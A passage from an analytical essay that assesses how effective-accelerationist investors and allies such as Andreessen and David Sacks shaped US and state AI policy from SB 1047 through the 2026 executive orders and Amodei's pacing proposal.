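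Andreessen's firm campaigned hard against the bill, as did Y Combinator, which organised a letter from more than a hundred start-ups. Like Andreessen, Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, had used the e/acc label. People who had used the label were more visibly involved in this case than in any other discussed here.

However, Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California. With so many opponents, Newsom might still have vetoed it if any one group had stayed out of the debate. He vetoed about one bill in six that year, so a veto did not need an unusual explanation.

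Newsom's stated reasons only partly match the accelerationists'. He shared their worry about harming innovation. But he also wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. An accelerationist would be unlikely to object that a law regulated too few models. Newsom added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

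Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. The campaign against SB 1047 probably helped weaken the law California eventually passed, though a panel of experts Newsom had appointed also recommended starting with transparency.

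### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's 2023 order set out eight principles for AI. The first principle in the White House text was that AI "must be safe and secure", which would require standardised evaluations. The order also made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government, a requirement that ABC News reports the Trump administration has since cancelled. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the official goal. It gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, according to PRIA's short summary, *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025).

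Andreessen and Horowitz had access to Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes Andreessen describing a three-hour dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club about ten days before the two investors endorsed him in July 2024. They had tried to meet Biden and failed. Techdirt concludes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner.

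The dates do not support that claim about the repeal. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before the dinner. Andreessen said only that he and Horowitz had "confirmed" the policy with Trump, which suggests that it already existed. New presidents also routinely undo their predecessors' work, and the AI order was one of 78 Biden actions that Trump revoked that day.

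The investors may have had more effect on the wording. The Republican platform, which the party released within days of the dinner, promised AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing", and the January order also uses the phrase "human flourishing". The founders of effective accelerationism had written in a Substack post that they wanted to "increase human flourishing". But philosophers, Catholic writers and conservative think tanks all use the phrase, so it is poor evidence that anyone copied it from the post.

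Horowitz recalled Trump saying at the dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. This suggests that Trump had his own reason to want fast development, one that the founding texts don't give.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The White House issued three more executive orders the same day, including one to promote exports of American AI technology.

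Sacks clearly influenced the plan, because he helped to write it. The text, which Chiang reproduces, lists his name with those of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, who was then also the national security adviser. It is less certain how the plan would have differed without Sacks. Its introduction calls the AI race "America's to win", and Kratsios and Rubio would surely have written something similar.

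The title of the first pillar, "Accelerate AI Innovation", probably doesn't come from the movement, though it resembles the movement's language. The first Trump administration, in which Kratsios also worked on technology policy, announced its AI strategy as "Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" in February 2019, three years before e/acc emerged.

The plan's support for open-weight models is closer to what accelerationists had asked for, and Andreessen's firm and Verdon had both campaigned for it. But in July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department had also advised against restricting such models, so the policy had supporters in both parties.

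Other parts of the plan would have disappointed the founders. It told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI. It called for laboratories to screen customers who order synthetic DNA. It promised that AI would complement American workers, not replace them. The plan therefore shows that an ally influenced many details of a policy that competition with China would have pushed in roughly the same direction.

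### The fight over state laws

The allies suffered their worst defeat in Congress three weeks before the plan appeared. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Sacks, Andreessen's firm and several of the largest AI companies wanted the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

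The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, also voted to remove it once he could see that it would fail. Even so, its supporters could not find a majority in the Republican-controlled Senate. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, said it would stop states from protecting children and musicians.

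The allies tried again that autumn, seeking to add similar language to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some states' broadband funding, and directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a national law for Congress to pass.

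The order is strong evidence of influence by allies. Congress had just refused the same policy twice, voters had not asked for it, and many Republican governors opposed it, so party politics would have led a president to leave the subject alone. The order also gives a role to Sacks, whom it identifies by his job title. The main difficulty is separating his influence from that of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which wanted a single national rule for ordinary commercial reasons. Without Sacks, they would still have lobbied, but they would have had no ally in the White House to write the order.

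The order fell far short of its aims, because a president cannot cancel a state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. In the week after Trump signed the order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, Alex Bores's safety law. She had negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. The industry may have gained more from lobbying in Albany than from the president's order.

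According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department followed the order in one case by joining a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The firm also reports that members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would have created national rules for AI and temporarily blocked some state laws. The industry's super PACs were still campaigning for such a law in the autumn.

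Montana passed the state law that most resembles the founders' own ideas. In April 2025 it became the first state to pass a "right to compute" act, which allows the government to restrict people's lawful use of computers only for a compelling reason. The act is close to the "second amendment for AI" that Verdon had been advocating, but there is no sign that the founders had a part in it. Its supporters in Montana argued from property rights and free speech, which libertarians were defending long before e/acc existed. The act also requires a risk management policy wherever AI controls critical infrastructure.

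### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In the spring of 2026 the administration came close to adopting a policy that its accelerationist allies disliked. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose to limit its release. Basu calls this the first serious challenge to the policy Sacks had helped build. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate within the administration, in which officials who worried about national security argued for more oversight.

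On 19 May the White House showed companies a draft order. It asked developers to submit certain frontier models for government review at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The review was voluntary, and the draft did not create a licensing system. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the draft.

Trump planned to sign the order that Thursday but called off the signing hours beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had phoned him that day to object, and that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had joined the last-minute campaign against it. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters. Twelve days later he signed a different version in private.

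Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the final order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. Developers of models above a certain threshold may then choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order forbids officials from turning this into a compulsory licensing or approval process.

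The sequence meets nearly every part of the test. A named ally with direct access objected to a draft, and the new text moved in the direction he wanted. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders had warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and could slow American laboratories while China raced ahead. The new text set a maximum period that was a third of the original minimum.

The best rival explanation is Trump's own dislike of regulation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and added that Sacks "hated it" too. This is probably true, but Trump had disliked regulation all year and was still going to sign the order until that Thursday. Something must have changed before the cancellation, and the calls are the obvious candidate. He may have learned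 only that day what the draft contained, but in that case it mattered a great deal who told him and how.

Company lobbying in general cannot explain the result either, because the leading companies disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the review even though the draft would have asked them to submit their models. That makes the objections of Sacks, who does not run an AI laboratory, look more important. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to exaggerate their side's success, but several news organisations reported the same basic story.

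There is much less evidence that the doctrine had influence. Semafor reported that the campaign succeeded because Musk and the others could appeal to "the accelerationist crowd", including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. The label was Semafor's, and none of these officials is known to have declared support for effective accelerationism. The arguments they heard were about speed and China. Musk is an especially poor example of a believer, since four months later he agreed with Amodei that AI companies should slow down.

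Whether 90 days is too long depends on whether companies are racing to sell the best model or to develop it. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety official, told ABC News in October that model generations were now weeks apart. If a company finishes a new model every eight weeks, a 90-day review keeps its customers one or two generations behind its newest model, but it can still release as many models because reviews can overlap. A Chinese rival four months behind could then close three-quarters of the gap in what customers can buy, compared with a quarter under a 30-day review. But the American company could keep using its best model for its own research during the review, so its technological lead would hardly shrink.

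The difference between the draft's 90 days and the final order's 30 may also be smaller than it looks. The draft counted back from release. Under the final order, as A&O Shearman describes it, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that defend important networks. If those partners then had the model for a month before the public did, the government would have it for about 60 days before release.

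Observers disagreed about who had won because they were using different starting points. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, wrote that the order was considerably softer than the industry had feared. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a major change towards oversight. The allies had won compared with the May draft, but they had lost ground compared with the policy of 2025, because the government was now asking to see new models before release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates the review but opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

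### Export controls and a managed launch

The allies' success did not keep the government out of AI for long. By late June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico this improvised approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and that they now wanted formal rules.

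The comparison is fair in one respect, although they had a reason to exaggerate because they were asking for something. Biden's order required large developers to report on their tests but did not let officials block a model. Trump's administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk.

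These decisions went against accelerationists' allies and even more clearly against their doctrine. Verdon mainly fears a government that decides which companies may use powerful AI, and officials were doing this one company at a time, without a published standard. National security is the most likely reason, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use probably made the company an easier target.

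Even if the May draft had become policy, a voluntary review would not have prevented the government from using its export powers as well. But companies would at least have known how long to wait and which models the review covered, so the allies may have brought this on themselves by weakening it.

Techdirt draws the harsher conclusion that Andreessen and Horowitz never cared about AI policy and supported Trump to gain access and power. The June decisions cannot prove this, because investors who sincerely wanted light regulation and misjudged Trump would have ended up in the same position.

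### Trump's September statements

In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and Amodei called for slower development. Trump responded in a series of posts on 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI needs no control.

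Sacks and his "All-In" co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as adding his own grievances to this account.

But "hoax" is a word Trump often uses. He has used it for climate change, the investigation into Russian interference, his impeachments and the Epstein files, and he put AI on the same list. His argument also differed from Sacks's. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's answer was that they wanted regulatory capture. In a reply to Amodei and Altman, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, Sacks said that demanding their preferred rules as a condition for slowing down would look like "blackmail". If Trump had just repeated what Sacks told him, he would probably not have been puzzled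 about the motive.

The posts also changed no policy by themselves, because Trump already opposed binding rules. They are at best suggestive evidence of the allies' influence on his message. They show no influence by the founders, whose hopes for machine successors Trump rejects.

Other Republicans were more cautious. JD Vance told companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop before asking the government for regulation. Like Sacks, he thought companies should act rather than the government, but effective accelerationists would not recommend stopping. Two Republican Senate candidates in close races moved further from Trump. Susan Collins wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks, and Mike Rogers said that "we must slow down development of AI", although a pro-AI group spent about $1 million supporting him in that campaign.

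Five days after the posts, Trump promised an "AI Force" and said he would not allow a slowdown, as CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reported. Yet on 29 September he held a White House signing ceremony for a voluntary safety accord. The 308-word accord commits the leading laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work. Trump called it "almost a constitution". It contains no penalties and closely resembles what Sacks had told the companies to do, which was to be careful without involving the government. Sacks may have influenced the accord, but Trump could also have wanted to answer the warnings before an election without giving anything up.

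### The czar post, Amodei's plan and the new Congress

Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead the renamed Super Intelligence Force also shows little influence by the allies, since Trump chose him over several candidates from their network. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If it does, officials will hear from many people who want stricter rules. The allies still have access, because Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen's firm, has one of the other three seats.

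The next test of accelerationist influence will come in Congress, where Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. A month before the election, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already preparing for Democratic control.

Amodei gave them a detailed proposal in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

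Amodei's wait is similar in length to the pre-release review that Sacks helped to defeat in May, but it would delay the laboratory's own research, while the review would have delayed only customers' access. Any faster-than-exponential progress would come from that research, so an effective accelerationist should dislike Amodei's wait much more than the May draft.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He has a point, because if every laboratory must wait equally long, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. But the plan is aimed at frontier laboratories, so most start-ups would not have to comply, and Anthropic would be among the first companies the government could stop.

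Neither the plan nor the reply is a government decision yet, and any law will need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even after gaining more than 40 seats, House Democrats would need roughly 30 Republicans to join them. Collins and Rogers, who were among the most likely Republican supporters, both lost and will not be in Congress.

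Sacks's access to Trump could therefore matter more in 2027 than it did before, because persuading Trump to veto a bill would usually be enough to stop it. But the allies also want Congress to act, because only a federal law can reliably override the state laws they object to. Democrats have little reason to pass one without binding safety rules in return. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 already combined national rules with a temporary block on some state laws. Under a bargain of that kind, the allies would have to choose between one strict federal law and many different state laws.
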